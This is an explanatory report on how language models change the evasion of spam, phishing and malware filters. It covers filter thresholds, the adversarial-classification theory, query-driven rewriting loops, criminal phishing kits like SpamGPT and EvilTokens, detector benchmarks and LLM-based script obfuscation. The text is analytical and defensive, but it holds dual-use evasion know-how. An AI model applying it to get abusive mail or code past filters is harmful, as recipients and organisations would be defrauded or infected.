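# Language models and the evasion of spam, moderation, fraud and malware filters

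## How filters catch abuse and what evading them means

Online services use filters to keep out material that would harm or annoy their users. A filter is an automated system that scores content, code or accounts and blocks whatever scores above a threshold. Email providers filter spam, social networks run classifiers that look for hate speech and threats, antivirus scanners examine programs, and banks and shops check accounts and payments for signs of fraud. Evasion means changing abusive material so that it gets past a filter and still serves its purpose. For example, altered spam must still sell something, and an altered malicious program must still run.

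For most of the history of filters, people had to think of each new way to evade them. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, describes how spammers and filter makers responded to each other. Spammers began by misspelling suspicious words and padding messages with innocent ones. In 2005 they moved the text into attached images, where text filters could not read it. Filter makers responded with software that extracts text from images and with signatures, fixed patterns that match material from earlier attacks. Spammers then added visual noise to the images, filter makers trained classifiers on how the images looked, and image spam declined.

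Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take over much of that work. They can reword a message or restructure a script in seconds, as often as someone asks. How much easier this makes evasion depends on what the filter measures and how much stricter its operator can make it.

### From a score to a verdict

Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* explains that the open-source spam filter tests each email against a list of rules, adds up the scores of the rules that match, and marks the email as spam if the total reaches a threshold. The documentation describes the default threshold of 5.0 points as quite aggressive and advises internet providers to use something like 8 or 10. It also gives an example of a spam message that matched six rules but scored only 1.3 points, on a system with a threshold of 9.

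Commercial filters draw on more evidence but also reduce it to a score. Microsoft gives each message a spam confidence level; 5 or 6 means spam, and 7 to 9 high-confidence spam. The verdict determines where the message goes, usually the junk folder or quarantine. *What triggers Microsoft's Defender filtering layer* (Kyalo, 2025), a Microsoft employee's answer to a customer, describes the level as a sum of many signals, in which minor differences in content or routing can change the verdict.

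A small change can get a message past the filter only if its score is near the spam threshold. In SpamAssassin's own tests, 88% of spam scored above 10 points, twice the default threshold, and would need larger changes to get through.

The operator chooses the threshold at which the filter blocks an item, and any threshold leads to some errors. A false positive is a legitimate item that the filter blocks. jmason.ie's *On the effects of lowering your SpamAssassin threshold* (2008), by one of SpamAssassin's developers, gives error rates at several thresholds. The table applies these rates to a million messages, half of them spam. This is close to the actual share, as Kaspersky (2026), a security company, put spam at 44.99% of the world's email traffic in 2025.

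| Threshold | Legitimate mail blocked | Spam missed | Legitimate messages lost, per million | Spam delivered, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0.06% | 1.49% | 300 | 7,450 |
| 4.5 | 0.10% | 1.13% | 500 | 5,650 |
| 4.0 | 0.15% | 0.91% | 750 | 4,550 |
| 3.0 | 0.43% | 0.26% | 2,150 | 1,300 |

Lowering SpamAssassin's threshold from 5.0 to 3.0 removes more than four fifths of the missed spam but loses seven times as much legitimate mail, which most operators would not accept. Its developers chose a default at which false positives are much rarer than missed spam, because losing a message from a client or a hospital does more damage than letting through one more advertisement. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026), a regular test of commercial products, likewise counts a false positive five times as heavily as a missed spam in its scoring. When attackers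 find a way to lower their spam scores, the operator therefore cannot simply lower the threshold to match, because more legitimate mail would be lost.

Published false positive rates may not be comparable, because testers define them differently. Opus One's *Spam and statistics* describes a product whose false positives were 56.3% of the messages it flagged but 10.4% of all legitimate mail. The figures here are percentages of all legitimate mail.

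### Why a small loss of accuracy matters

If 500,000 of the same million messages are spam, a filter that misses 1% of the spam lets through 5,000 messages, and one that misses 5% lets through 25,000. Users therefore receive five times as much spam when the filter's detection rate falls by only four percentage points, from 99% to 95%.

Real products' catch rates can vary by more than this. Coro, one of the products in the VBSpam tests, caught 92.759% of spam in the March edition of Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2026) and 99.925% in June. Out of half a million spam messages, it would let through about 36,200 at the March rate and 375 at the June rate. Another product, Bitdefender's, scored almost identically in both rounds, which suggests that Coro's filter changed, not that March's spam was unusually hard to catch. At Gmail's scale, even tenths of a percentage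 point make a visible difference. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* says Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute and more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. If the true rate were exactly 99.9%, about 10,000 would get through each minute; at 99.5%, about 50,000 would.

A filter's evasion rate is the share of the abusive items it blocked that get through after being changed. This differs from its miss rate, which is the share of ordinary spam it lets through. Suppose a filter with a 1% miss rate receives 500,000 spam messages and lets 5,000 through. If an attacker rewrites all of them and the evasion rate is 10%, then 49,500 of the 495,000 blocked messages now get through. The original 5,000 presumably still do, so about eleven times as much spam arrives as before.

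This is also why good results on everyday traffic don't show how well a filter resists evasion. In the June 2026 test, which used 97,781 spam emails, nine of eleven products caught more than 99.3% and blocked none of the ordinary legitimate messages. The free version of Rspamd, an open-source filter, caught 68% and blocked 3.31% of legitimate mail. So the best current filters are very good at catching the spam that people send, but nobody in the test rewrote blocked spam to get it through. The test also included only 1,177 legitimate messages, and a filter with SpamAssassin's old false positive rate of 0.06% would have about a 50% chance of blocking none of them.

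### Four kinds of signal

A filter bases its score on four kinds of evidence, which differ in who controls them: the wording of a message or the code of a program, the links and infrastructure behind it, the sender's identity and history, and behaviour over time.

Attackers fully control the wording of their messages and the code of their programs. Filters examine these using rules about suspicious phrases, signatures, statistical models of vocabulary, and static analysis, which judges a program by its text without running it. A language model can change all of this wording and code, and Microsoft has observed that most malicious use of AI centres on producing text, code or media.

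Links and infrastructure include the web addresses in a message, the servers that sent it and the pages it leads to. Microsoft (2026) scans links while mail is in transit and again when the user clicks, because a page that is harmless at delivery may later become a fake sign-in form. A model can help write such a page, or the scripts that set up a server, but it cannot change a domain's registration date or remove earlier fraud reports from other companies' blocklists. New domains and servers cost money, and being new makes them suspicious.

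Rewriting a message doesn't change who sent it or give the sender's account five years of normal correspondence. Email authentication checks whether a message really comes from the domain it names, and filters also look for impersonation and for first contact between two parties. Attackers can steal or borrow an established identity and history, though, as they did in the hardest cases that Răileanu and Luca describe. One phishing email arrived through the ordinary notification system of Jira, a workplace tool, and benefited from Jira's good reputation. Another, probably sent from a hijacked business account, passed every authentication check with a short, plain text that took no skill to write.

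Behavioural analysis judges programs and accounts by their behaviour over time: what a program does once it runs, how fast an account sends messages, whom it contacts and how many recipients complain. AI agents, which are models that operate software on their own, can influence this evidence to some degree by varying their pace and imitating a user's habits. But the abuse still has to happen at some point, since bulk spam must reach many people and ransomware must encrypt files.

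Biggio and Roli point out that a disguise works only if it changes something the filter measures. In their malware example, adding code that never executes may confuse a detector that scans the program's text, but it has no effect on one that monitors the program as it runs.

Old figures for Apache SpamAssassin roughly show how much signals outside the text contribute to filtering. *SpamAssassin 'required_score' Thresholds and Accuracy*, on jmason.ie, explains that the developers measure the program with different families of rules switched on. In a 2009 test without network rules, which check things like whether a sender is on a blocklist, the program caught 79.9% of spam and blocked 0.98% of legitimate mail. With those rules, it caught 99.5% and blocked 0.33%. Adjusting the threshold could not have reduced both kinds of error at once. The comparison somewhat overstates the value of network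 rules, since both runs left out the component that learns from the words in a user's mail, and modern text classifiers are far better than hand-written rules.

Microsoft's *AI vs. AI* (2025) analyses a phishing campaign in which attackers had apparently used a language model to disguise the code in an attachment. Microsoft's filter blocked it based on infrastructure, behaviour and message context, which the company describes as "largely unaffected by an attacker's use of AI". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Generated Code Used in Phishing Campaign Blocked by Microsoft*, the signs included an odd addressing pattern, an unusual file type and a domain already linked to phishing. The case shows that such signals can be enough when the code is well disguised, but not how often they are, because this is a vendor's account of a success and campaigns that get past everything do not produce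 such reports.

### The early theory: filtering as a game

Computer scientists worked out much of the logic of evasion two decades ago, with spam as the test case. Spammers change their messages in response to filters, but standard machine learning assumes that the data do not react to the classifier. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) therefore models filtering as a game between the filter and the spammer. Each mistake counts against the filter. The spammer gains when a message gets through, but each change to the message counts against the spammer because it makes the message a little worse at selling.

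Their filter was naive Bayes, then the standard method. It gives each word a weight, the logarithm of how much more often the word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, and adds the weights into a total score *s*. It blocks the message if *s* exceeds a threshold *T*. The difference *s* − *T* is the gap that the adversary must close. The adversary looks for the cheapest set of changes that closes it, and makes them only if their total cost *W* is below the gain *G* from getting through:

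*W* < *G*

*T* rises with the weight an operator gives to false positives. With the values Dalvi and colleagues used, if one false positive is as bad as ten missed spams, the filter should block a message only when the odds that it is spam exceed 5.5 to 1. If one false positive is as bad as a thousand missed spams, the odds must exceed 500 to 1. The higher threshold makes evasion easier, because the adversary doesn't have to lower a message's odds as far to get it through.

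An early experiment tested spam filters on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. Before any attack, the plain filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the adversary could add up to 20 words to each message, it missed all 481, while a filter that took the adversary's best strategy into account missed 93, about the same as the plain filter before the attack. The adversary-aware filter did worse when the adversary could only swap words for synonyms, missing 164 messages to the plain filter's 408. Substitution that keeps the meaning leaves less odd material for a prepared filter to look for than padding does. Of the attacks in this early work, swapping synonyms with a dictionary is the closest to what a language model does with whole sentences.

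The defence also relied on generous assumptions, namely that each side knew the other's costs and that the filter knew exactly which strategy it faced. When the two sides kept responding to each other in the word-adding game, they never reached a stable state. Words that helped spam get through in one round became suspicious in the next, spammers stopped using them, and then they became useful again.

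Real attackers do not see a filter's weights, but they may have query access, meaning they can submit items and see the verdicts, for instance by sending mail to their own account. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) proved that for linear filters, which add up weighted features as naive Bayes does, the number of queries such an attacker needs grows only polynomially with the number of features, so the search stays feasible even for large filters. If the filter only checks whether each word is present, their method is guaranteed to find a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

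In practice the method did better than its guarantee. Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients. The median disguise required changing 10 to 34 words, depending on the filter and the attacker's word list, and more than half the disguises were within 17% of the fewest changes possible. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000. In 16.3% of runs against one filter and 27.6% against the other, the method failed at the start because it could not find a first word that made a difference.

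Thousands of test messages are a lot for one piece of spam, and an account that sends them also creates a behavioural signal. But Lowd and Meek designed their method to make the proofs easy, and expected that attackers could use far fewer messages. Later results support this, at least for laboratory classifiers. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025), five automated attacks averaged roughly 140 to 330 queries a message. Those attacks had an easier task, since they needed only a disguise that worked and didn't have to keep changes to the message close to the minimum.

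An attacker without query access can still rely on transfer, the tendency of an item that evades one filter to evade others. Biggio and Roli describe attackers who build a substitute filter from similar data, work against it in private, and then test the result on the real target. Limits on queries therefore slow attackers down but do not shut them out. How well evasion transfers varies from filter to filter and must be tested.

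Lowd and Meek left open whether knowledge that defeats a filter today still helps attackers after the filter has been retrained. Retraining clearly affects the filter's own performance. In the test statistics packaged with version 4.0.2 of Apache SpamAssassin, the base rules caught 36.4% of spam, and new rules and scores raised that to 86.1%, while false positives rose from 2.0% to 2.75%. Another proposal was to make verdicts partly random, so that attackers have no fixed boundary to find; *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) gives a formal argument for it. Both ideas concern durability, meaning how long a safeguard keeps its measured performance once attackers respond to it. A fixed set of attacks is a poor test of durability. Measuring it requires an adaptive attacker, one who changes the attack in response to the defence.

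### What language models change

The theory does not depend on language models, but they change the cost of each move and therefore the attacker's side of the inequality above.

The most obvious change is that language models can produce an endless supply of unique variants. A signature recognises only what has appeared before, so it is less useful if every copy is new. Attackers had already automated some of this variation. Google reports that 63% of the malicious documents Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next. Gmail still blocks them, so variation alone does not defeat a filter that looks beyond exact matches. Language models also make it easy to reword text or code without changing its meaning, which older tools did badly.

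Models can also revise text after a filter rejects it. Lowd and Meek's attacker followed a fixed procedure over a word list, whereas a model can use the verdict on one version to reconsider the whole text and write the next, without human involvement. This makes verdicts more valuable to attackers, so restricting who can obtain them matters more.

Finally, the disguises look natural. Misspellings and stray words got spam past some filters but helped others catch it, and a fluent rewrite has neither. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) used mathematical representations of emails to compare their meaning, and found model-written phishing closer to legitimate mail than older phishing was. Some of that difference may be due to age, because the older material included a collection from 2005. Similarity to legitimate mail is also only a reason to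 expect evasion, and the comparison doesn't measure how often filters miss these emails. However, Microsoft's analysts noticed that the disguised code in the 2025 campaign was more complex and verbose than a person would normally write. It is doubtful that such traces of machine authorship are reliable enough to block on, at least in ordinary prose.

### Passing a filter is not persuading a person

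A message evades a filter if the filter lets it through, and it persuades a person if the person believes it and acts on it. These are separate claims that need separate evidence, but much writing on AI and phishing treats them as one. For example, *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that model-written emails "bypass conventional filters and deceive human recipients". *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites a different finding for each claim. The first is that emails from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, rival human-written attacks in persuasiveness, and the second is that rewording by a model substantially lowers the accuracy of detectors such as Gmail's filter, SpamAssassin and Proofpoint.

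Studies of persuasion can report large effects that have no bearing on whether a message gets past a filter. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared 6,000 reported phishing emails, 3,937 of which counted as targeted attacks, with emails that models had written from people's public social media posts. Of the real emails, 8.6% were personalised, against 75% to 92% of the model-written ones. Recipients might find the model-written emails more convincing, but a filter that blocks a message because of the domain it links to will block it however well it is written.

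Filter evasion and persuasive writing multiply each other's effects, so it helps to keep them separate. In controlled simulations, between about 9% and 20% of people fall for a phishing message. If a filter misses 1% of 500,000 phishing messages, 5,000 reach inboxes and deceive 450 to 1,000 people. If it misses 5%, 25,000 reach inboxes, and even the least persuasive writing deceives 2,250 people.

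Evading a filter can also conflict with keeping the abuse effective. A phishing email relies on its urgent request and link, which are among the things a filter looks for, so a rewrite that removes them may pass because the email no longer does anything. Similarly, a malicious program may pass because it no longer runs, or an insult because it is so veiled that its target misses it. Dalvi and colleagues penalized the adversary for every change to account for this conflict. An experiment that counts only what got past the filter therefore measures an upper limit on successful evasion, unless someone also checked that the altered items still worked.

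## Spam and phishing email

Spam was the test case for the early theory of evasion. Criminals can now buy kits that use language models against spam filters. A kit's effect depends on which part of the filter it attacks. Mail filters combine four main checks: they compare a message's words with those of past spam, look for similarity to known campaigns, examine links and attachments, and verify the sender.

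### What changes when every message differs

The check on words scores a message by the words it contains, as the naive Bayes filter in the early experiments did, so it can block a message that nobody has sent before.

The similarity check reduces each message to a short fingerprint and counts how often that fingerprint arrives across all of the provider's users. Suppose a provider blocks a fingerprint after 20 complaints, and one recipient in a hundred complains. If a campaign sends 100,000 identical messages, the provider starts blocking them after about 2,000 deliveries. If all 100,000 differ, each fingerprint occurs only once, so none reaches 20 complaints and this check blocks none of the messages.

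Variation weakens word statistics too, though less directly. A classifier can learn the vocabulary of a single-text campaign from the first complaints, but it learns more slowly when a campaign uses thousands of texts, because the same evidence is spread over many more words. A language model can also write in the ordinary vocabulary of business mail, which lowers the message's spam score from the start.

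Before language models, criminals varied their messages with templates of interchangeable phrases, a technique that marketers call spintax. A template with ten slots and three options for each gives 59,049 different messages, but most of the text stays the same, so filters that use fingerprints tolerant of small changes can still match it. A language model can cheaply reword the whole message. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 7,700 people at a university, in which emails tailored to individual recipients cost about $0.03 each. The click rate was 10.0% for these emails and 3.9% for generic ones. The experiment did not measure how many of the emails a filter would have stopped.

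Rewording a phishing email doesn't change where its links lead or what its attachments do. If ten thousand differently worded messages link to the same fake sign-in page, they all stop working when the filter blocks that page. Microsoft also blocked an attachment whose code a language model had probably disguised.

Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) shows how much a phishing campaign can depend on its infrastructure. Phishing linked to Tycoon2FA, a phishing kit, averaged 15.1 million messages a month in the second half of 2025. After an operation to disrupt the kit, the volume fell to 1.2 million in June 2026, a 92% drop that better-written messages could not have prevented. The figure covers only one kit, and some of its customers may have switched to others.

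Sender authentication uses three standards. With SPF, the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature that the receiving provider can verify. DMARC ties both to the address that the recipient sees, and lets the domain owner specify what providers should do with mail that fails. Rewording a message cannot forge the signature, but authentication proves only which domain the message came from, and a criminal who registers a domain can set up all three standards for it. Microsoft has also described phishing campaigns that spoof companies' own domains by exploiting complicated mail routing and badly configured protections.

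Filters can still check links, attachments and authentication when an email's wording changes, but attackers have other ways to evade those checks. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* does not separate these methods from changes in wording. It reports a warning from Kaseya, a software company, that attackers can now drop the repeated templates that filters detect, which fits the mechanism above. It also quotes a claim that suspicious domains and obvious links are disappearing as signals. If they are, it is because criminals have found better places to host their pages.

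### What the criminal kits offer

Three kits on the criminal market combine a language model with tools for sending bulk mail. The details come from two security companies, in Varonis's *SpamGPT* (2025) and Abnormal AI's *InboxPrime AI* (2025), and from Udinmwen's TechRadar news article *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (2026), which carries the tag of Varonis's research team.

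| Kit | Date of report | Price | Advertised functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpamGPT | September 2025 | $5,000 | Writes phishing emails, manages sending accounts, tests whether messages reach the inbox |
| InboxPrime AI | December 2025 | $1,000, one-off, including source code | Writes emails, varies each copy, checks for likely spam triggers, sends through Gmail accounts |
| TheMailer | November 2026 | $6,000 | Connects to six chatbots, tests emails against spam filters, rewrites the ones that they block |

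Much of what these kits do doesn't require AI. SpamGPT's dashboard resembles commercial marketing software, with campaign schedules and delivery statistics. InboxPrime AI writes its emails with a model but varies the copies with spintax, a template format that lists alternative phrases to choose from at random. It sends them through Gmail's web interface from hijacked or throwaway accounts. Because the messages really come from Gmail, this probably helps them pass authentication more than any wording could.

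Testing is the function closest to the theory of query access. SpamGPT sends trial messages to accounts that the attacker controls and reports whether they landed in the inbox or the spam folder, leaving the user to decide what to change. InboxPrime AI's checker looks for common triggers in a draft and suggests corrections based on assumptions about filters in general. TheMailer reportedly goes furthest, automatically rewriting blocked messages until they get through. Lowd and Meek studied the same loop, but with a word list instead of a chatbot. However, landing in the spam folder doesn't show whether the text, the link or the sender was the cause, and rewriting the text helps only if the text was the problem.

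All of these descriptions come from advertisements. SpamGPT's sellers guaranteed delivery to inboxes at Gmail, Outlook, Yahoo and Microsoft 365. But Information Age's *SpamGPT turns AI into phishing playbook* describes a Telegram post that still promised the "first major release", so the sellers may have advertised more than they had built. Neither Varonis nor Abnormal AI reports sending a kit's emails through a real filter to see how many passed. TheMailer's promise to rewrite a message until it gets through should also count as advertising until someone tests it.

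Varonis' *Meet Bluekit* (2026) describes a phishing kit advertised as having more than 40 website templates, automated domain registration and an AI assistant. According to Fixed Intel, a site that republishes security news, Varonis tested a limited version of the assistant, and its output still contained placeholders. The full version may be better. For a buyer trying to avoid blocklists, the automated domain registration could be more useful than the assistant.

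A tool's price is some evidence of demand but little evidence of how well the tool works. Abnormal AI counts about 1,300 members in the network around InboxPrime AI, which it sees as a sign of an active community. It suggests several reasons for the change from a subscription to a one-off sale, including that the developer wanted to cash out. A seller with a reliable way to get email into Gmail inboxes would have good reason to keep it secret, because Google's engineers can also buy the source code for $1,000.

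The security companies also have products to sell, so their accounts are not neutral measurements. Abnormal AI sells filters that look for unusual behaviour, and its article concludes that behavioural AI can keep up with kits like this one but fixed rules cannot. Less than a year later its competitor Proofpoint argued nearly the opposite, though both may be partly right. According to The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026), Proofpoint holds that AI-written phishing weakens detection based on behaviour alone, and it recommends its own method of judging a message's intent.

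There is better evidence that criminals want AI features than that the features work. Sellers keep adding them. For example, Maundrill (2026), in *New PhaaS Platform Uses AI to Craft Phishing Lures and Mask Malicious*, reports on Athena StealthRoute, a phishing service with an "AI Studio".

### EvilTokens and the rise in device-code phishing

Device-code phishing, which has been used in real attacks, exploits a sign-in method meant for televisions, printers and other devices without a proper keyboard. The method lets people sign in by typing a short code on a separate phone or computer. The attacker gets the victim to enter the attacker's code on Microsoft's real sign-in page. When the victim completes the login, including any second factor, the attacker gains access to the account.

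Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress saw 1,380% more device-code phishing in the first four months of 2026 than in the second half of 2025, nearly a fifteenfold rise. If these are plain counts, the monthly rate rose about 22-fold, because the later period is two months shorter. No two phishing messages were identical across hundreds of incidents. Huntress' *EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing* reports that one wave hit 344 organisations.

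Some trade reports attribute the whole rise to one service, as SC Media does in the headline *EvilTokens phishing service scales attacks 1,380% with AI integration* (2026). Axios reports more cautiously that Huntress linked much of the activity to phishing services in general, which rent out ready-made attacks by subscription. Huntress's other publications support this broader account. *We Need to Talk About Device Code Phishing* attributes a surge in March 2026 to EvilTokens but notes that rival services such as Kali365 have begun to offer the same attack, which uses a technique about six years old.

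EvilTokens was nevertheless a large operation. By Microsoft's count, it compromised more than 12,000 inboxes at over 10,000 organisations after it appeared in February 2026. IntelFusions' *Microsoft disrupts AI phishing kit that hit 12,000 inboxes* (2026) gives its price as $1,500 to start, then $500 a month, while SC Media reports subscription tiers from $600 to $1,500. Customers got 44 email themes, hosting on services that security teams trust, and an AI assistant. In September, Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) announced that the company and its partners had disrupted the operation. *Microsoft takes down AI-boosted phishing tool that hit 12,000 accounts* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports two arrests and the seizure of dozens of websites.

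According to IntelFusions, the AI assistant in EvilTokens read through a victim's stolen mailbox to work out who in the company could move money. This makes each successful attack more profitable, but it doesn't help the phishing email get past filters because it happens after the email has arrived.

Huntress says that attackers personalised their messages fast enough to outpace filters, but its figures cannot show this because they come from incidents at organisations it protects and leave out the emails that filters blocked. Without the number of blocked emails, nobody can calculate an evasion rate. Incidents could have risen fifteenfold because filters got worse, or because fifteen times as many criminals tried the technique while filters caught the same share as before. The spread of subscription kits makes the second explanation at least plausible.

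It is also unclear how much the messages differed. Axios reports the lack of identical messages as a sign that attackers used generative AI, which is likely enough given what EvilTokens sold. But a fixed template with each recipient's name and employer filled in would also produce 344 different emails. The difference matters for filters because a loose fingerprint would match most of the templated emails but few that a model had completely rewritten.

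The infrastructure varied much less than the wording. Huntress' *Microsoft 365 Device Code Phishing is Still Evolving* traces the EvilTokens surge to Railway, a legitimate cloud host. Huntress tied 533 events in a later wave, over 18 days in April, to a single IP address at another host, BL Networks. Blocking that address would have stopped all of those attempts, whatever their emails looked like. However, Huntress saw this pattern in sign-in records, which mail filters do not normally examine. Blocking all of Railway would also have cut off its honest customers.

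### Laboratory tests of detectors

In controlled tests, researchers know how many phishing messages went in, so they can calculate the share that detectors catch. The broadest comparison is in *SoK* (2026), a review of 56 papers by Chen, Wu and colleagues that includes its own benchmark. They tested ten phishing detectors, five from academic research and five from industry, including SpamAssassin and Rspamd, on public collections of human-written and model-written messages. All ten ran as released, without extra training.

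Their main measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which takes both kinds of error into account:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

*TP* is the number of phishing messages caught and *FN* the number missed; *TN* is the number of legitimate messages passed and *FP* the number flagged. A perfect detector scores 1 and one that does no better than chance scores 0, so a detector cannot score well by flagging everything.

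Nine of the ten detectors scored lower on model-written mail. SecureNet, an academic detector and the best on human-written phishing, fell from 0.7791 to 0.5276. Only Email Agent, an industrial detector, improved, from 0.2174 to 0.2749, which is still poor. Chen and colleagues caution that the human-written and model-written collections also differ in other ways, so unfamiliar topics or formats may explain some of the drop.

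A second experiment avoids that problem. It compared different ways of rewriting the same 1,600 phishing messages. One method mostly replaced words with synonyms, and another let the model rewrite more freely. The table gives the MCC of five of the ten detectors.

| Detector | Synonym replacement | Free rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| PhishingV3 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| ScamLLM | 0.57 | 0.01 |
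| SpamAssassin | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Rspamd | 0.09 | 0.13 |

Free rewriting reduced ScamLLM to chance performance and greatly weakened the two strongest detectors. But SpamAssassin and three other detectors did better on the free rewrites than on the synonym swaps. An attacker who tunes messages to evade one filter may therefore make them easier for another to catch. The scores compare one rewrite with another and leave out the original messages, so they do not give evasion rates.

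The results also depended on which model wrote the phishing, so the same filter can look adequate or useless in a test that uses only one model. With the same prompts and procedure for every model, SecureNet caught only 7.4% of the phishing written by DeepSeek, a Chinese model, while XGBoost, a detector that analyses writing style, caught 87.8%. But XGBoost's MCC on that mail was only 0.20, so it must have flagged a good deal of legitimate mail too. Rspamd's MCC was 0.32 on DeepSeek's phishing and zero on phishing from GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude.

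Chen and colleagues also compared phishing that both SecureNet and PhishingV3 caught with phishing that only SecureNet caught. Urgent language was 23 to 41 percentage points less common in the messages that PhishingV3 missed, and requests to log in or submit information were also less common. A conversational tone made no significant difference. PhishingV3 seems to depend on explicit demands, which also make phishing emails work. The rewrites kept the purpose of the original messages, but the benchmark did not test whether people would still act on them.

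Language models are changing legitimate email too. The researchers scored messages for persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority or scarcity. In human-written email, every reported combination of techniques scored higher in phishing than in legitimate messages. In model-written email, only two combinations did, and only slightly. The models made phishing more persuasive, but for most combinations they raised the scores of legitimate messages even more. If this pattern holds, filters that use these cues will lose accuracy as ordinary people write their email with chatbots, even if criminals don't change their methods.

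These results apply mainly to the check on words, because the benchmark covers detectors that focus on text. Chen and colleagues list as one limitation that it lacks signals available to working mail systems. Such signals can matter a great deal, as SpamAssassin's 2009 test with and without network rules showed. An email provider running SpamAssassin might therefore block messages that it missed in the laboratory.

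Smaller studies disagree about how much model-written mail hurts a text classifier. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* cites an earlier experiment in which accuracy fell from 96% to 78% on spam written by ChatGPT. Before classifying a message, the paper's own detectors correct its spelling and split words that spammers have run together. Trained on phishing from 2005 to 2014, they reached 94.26% accuracy on conventional phishing from 2015 to 2024.

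That figure is less impressive than it looks because 83% of the test messages were legitimate, so a program that passed everything would have been 83% accurate. The F1 score, which combines the share of phishing caught with the share of flagged messages that were phishing, was 84.39%. All the legitimate mail came from one company, Enron, and dated from 2002 or earlier, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell Enron's office correspondence from everything else.

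The same paper also tested emails written by ChatGPT and Llama, an open-weight model, and describes its detectors as resilient to them. Spelling correction can hardly be the reason, since models make few spelling mistakes. More likely, a classifier trained on old examples recognises the subject, because model-written phishing is still about accounts, payments and passwords, as phishing was in 2005.

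Chen and colleagues describe another detector, by Nahmias and colleagues, which uses language models to infer signs of manipulation in an email and then classifies the email by those signs. Nahmias and colleagues trained the classifier only on traditional phishing and harmless mail, whose style differs substantially from that of model-written phishing. The signs of manipulation still carried over to model-written phishing. This seems to conflict with the finding that persuasion no longer separates phishing from legitimate mail once models write both. Both results could hold if manipulation stands out against mail written by people but much less against mail written by chatbots. Such a detector therefore needs testing on legitimate model-written mail, where false positives are most likely.

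## Malicious code and antivirus scanners

Phishing emails often lead to malicious code, either in an attachment or on a linked page. Rewriting code leaves less room for error than rewriting an email, because one misplaced character may stop a program from running, while a reader can overlook a clumsy sentence. But rewritten code is easier to test. An attacker can run it to see whether it still works, and there is no such quick test of whether a reworded email still deceives people.

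### How scanners judge a program

Antivirus scanners use signatures, static analysis and behavioural analysis. The simplest signature is a hash, a short value computed from a file's entire contents. Changing one character of the file produces a different hash, so a hash matches only exact copies. Other signatures match a distinctive stretch of code and still work when the rest of the file changes.

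Unlike signatures, static analysis can catch malware that nobody has seen before. Many static scanners are classifiers trained on large collections of harmful and harmless files. EMBER, a public classifier from 2018 that researchers often use as a test target, examines features such as a file's size, the system functions it calls, the text inside it and how often each byte value occurs. According to Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, EMBER's developers reported that the original version caught about 93% of malware with a false positive rate below 0.1%, and more than 98% with a rate below 1%. As with a spam filter, an operator who sets the threshold to catch more malware will also flag more harmless files.

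Behavioural analysis runs a program in a sandbox (an isolated test machine) or watches it on the user's own computer, looking for actions such as deleting backups or sending passwords to an unfamiliar server. This takes longer than reading a file, and attackers can also evade it. Some scripts act only for visitors who meet certain conditions, and others delete themselves when they detect a test machine.

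Rewriting works against the first two methods because many different programs can produce the same behaviour. A programmer can rename a variable or split a function in two without changing what the program does. These edits change the hash and some of the features a static classifier measures, but not the actions a behavioural scanner monitors.

### The traces that disguise leaves

Obfuscation, which makes code hard to read without changing what it does, is common in harmless software. ThreatDown's *Has AI changed malicious script obfuscation techniques?* points out that legitimate websites obfuscate their code to protect it from copying. One popular obfuscator for JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, has more than 180,000 downloads a week. A scanner that blocked every obfuscated script would produce many false positives.

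Scanners can still recognise the work of particular tools. A conventional obfuscator makes a fixed set of changes, and defenders can run the same tool to learn what its output looks like. That output also tends to look random. One measure of randomness is entropy:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of the text made up of character *i*. A text that uses 64 characters equally often has an entropy of 6 bits per character. Ordinary code has lower entropy because it uses some characters much more often than others, while scrambled or encoded text comes closer to the maximum.

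Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, disguised a random selection of scripts, once with a conventional obfuscator and once with a language model. Unit 42's *Now You See Me, Now You Don’t* reports that the model's versions were much closer in entropy to the originals than the obfuscator's were. The model's code was also readable and used plausible names. ThreatDown adds that a model could disguise each copy differently, so defenders would have no standard output to learn.

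These are reasons to expect model-written disguises to work better, but entropy does not measure whether a scanner lets a script through. ThreatDown also acknowledges that defenders cannot see how much attackers use AI for obfuscation. Its blog post infers AI use partly from the fact that new techniques appeared after chatbots became widely available.

### Unit 42's rewriting experiment

In an experiment published in December 2024, Unit 42 had a language model rewrite a few hundred malicious scripts and tested the new versions on its own static classifier. The verdict changed from malicious to benign in 88% of cases. The researchers discarded any version whose behaviour had changed, so this figure excludes scripts that passed only because they no longer worked.

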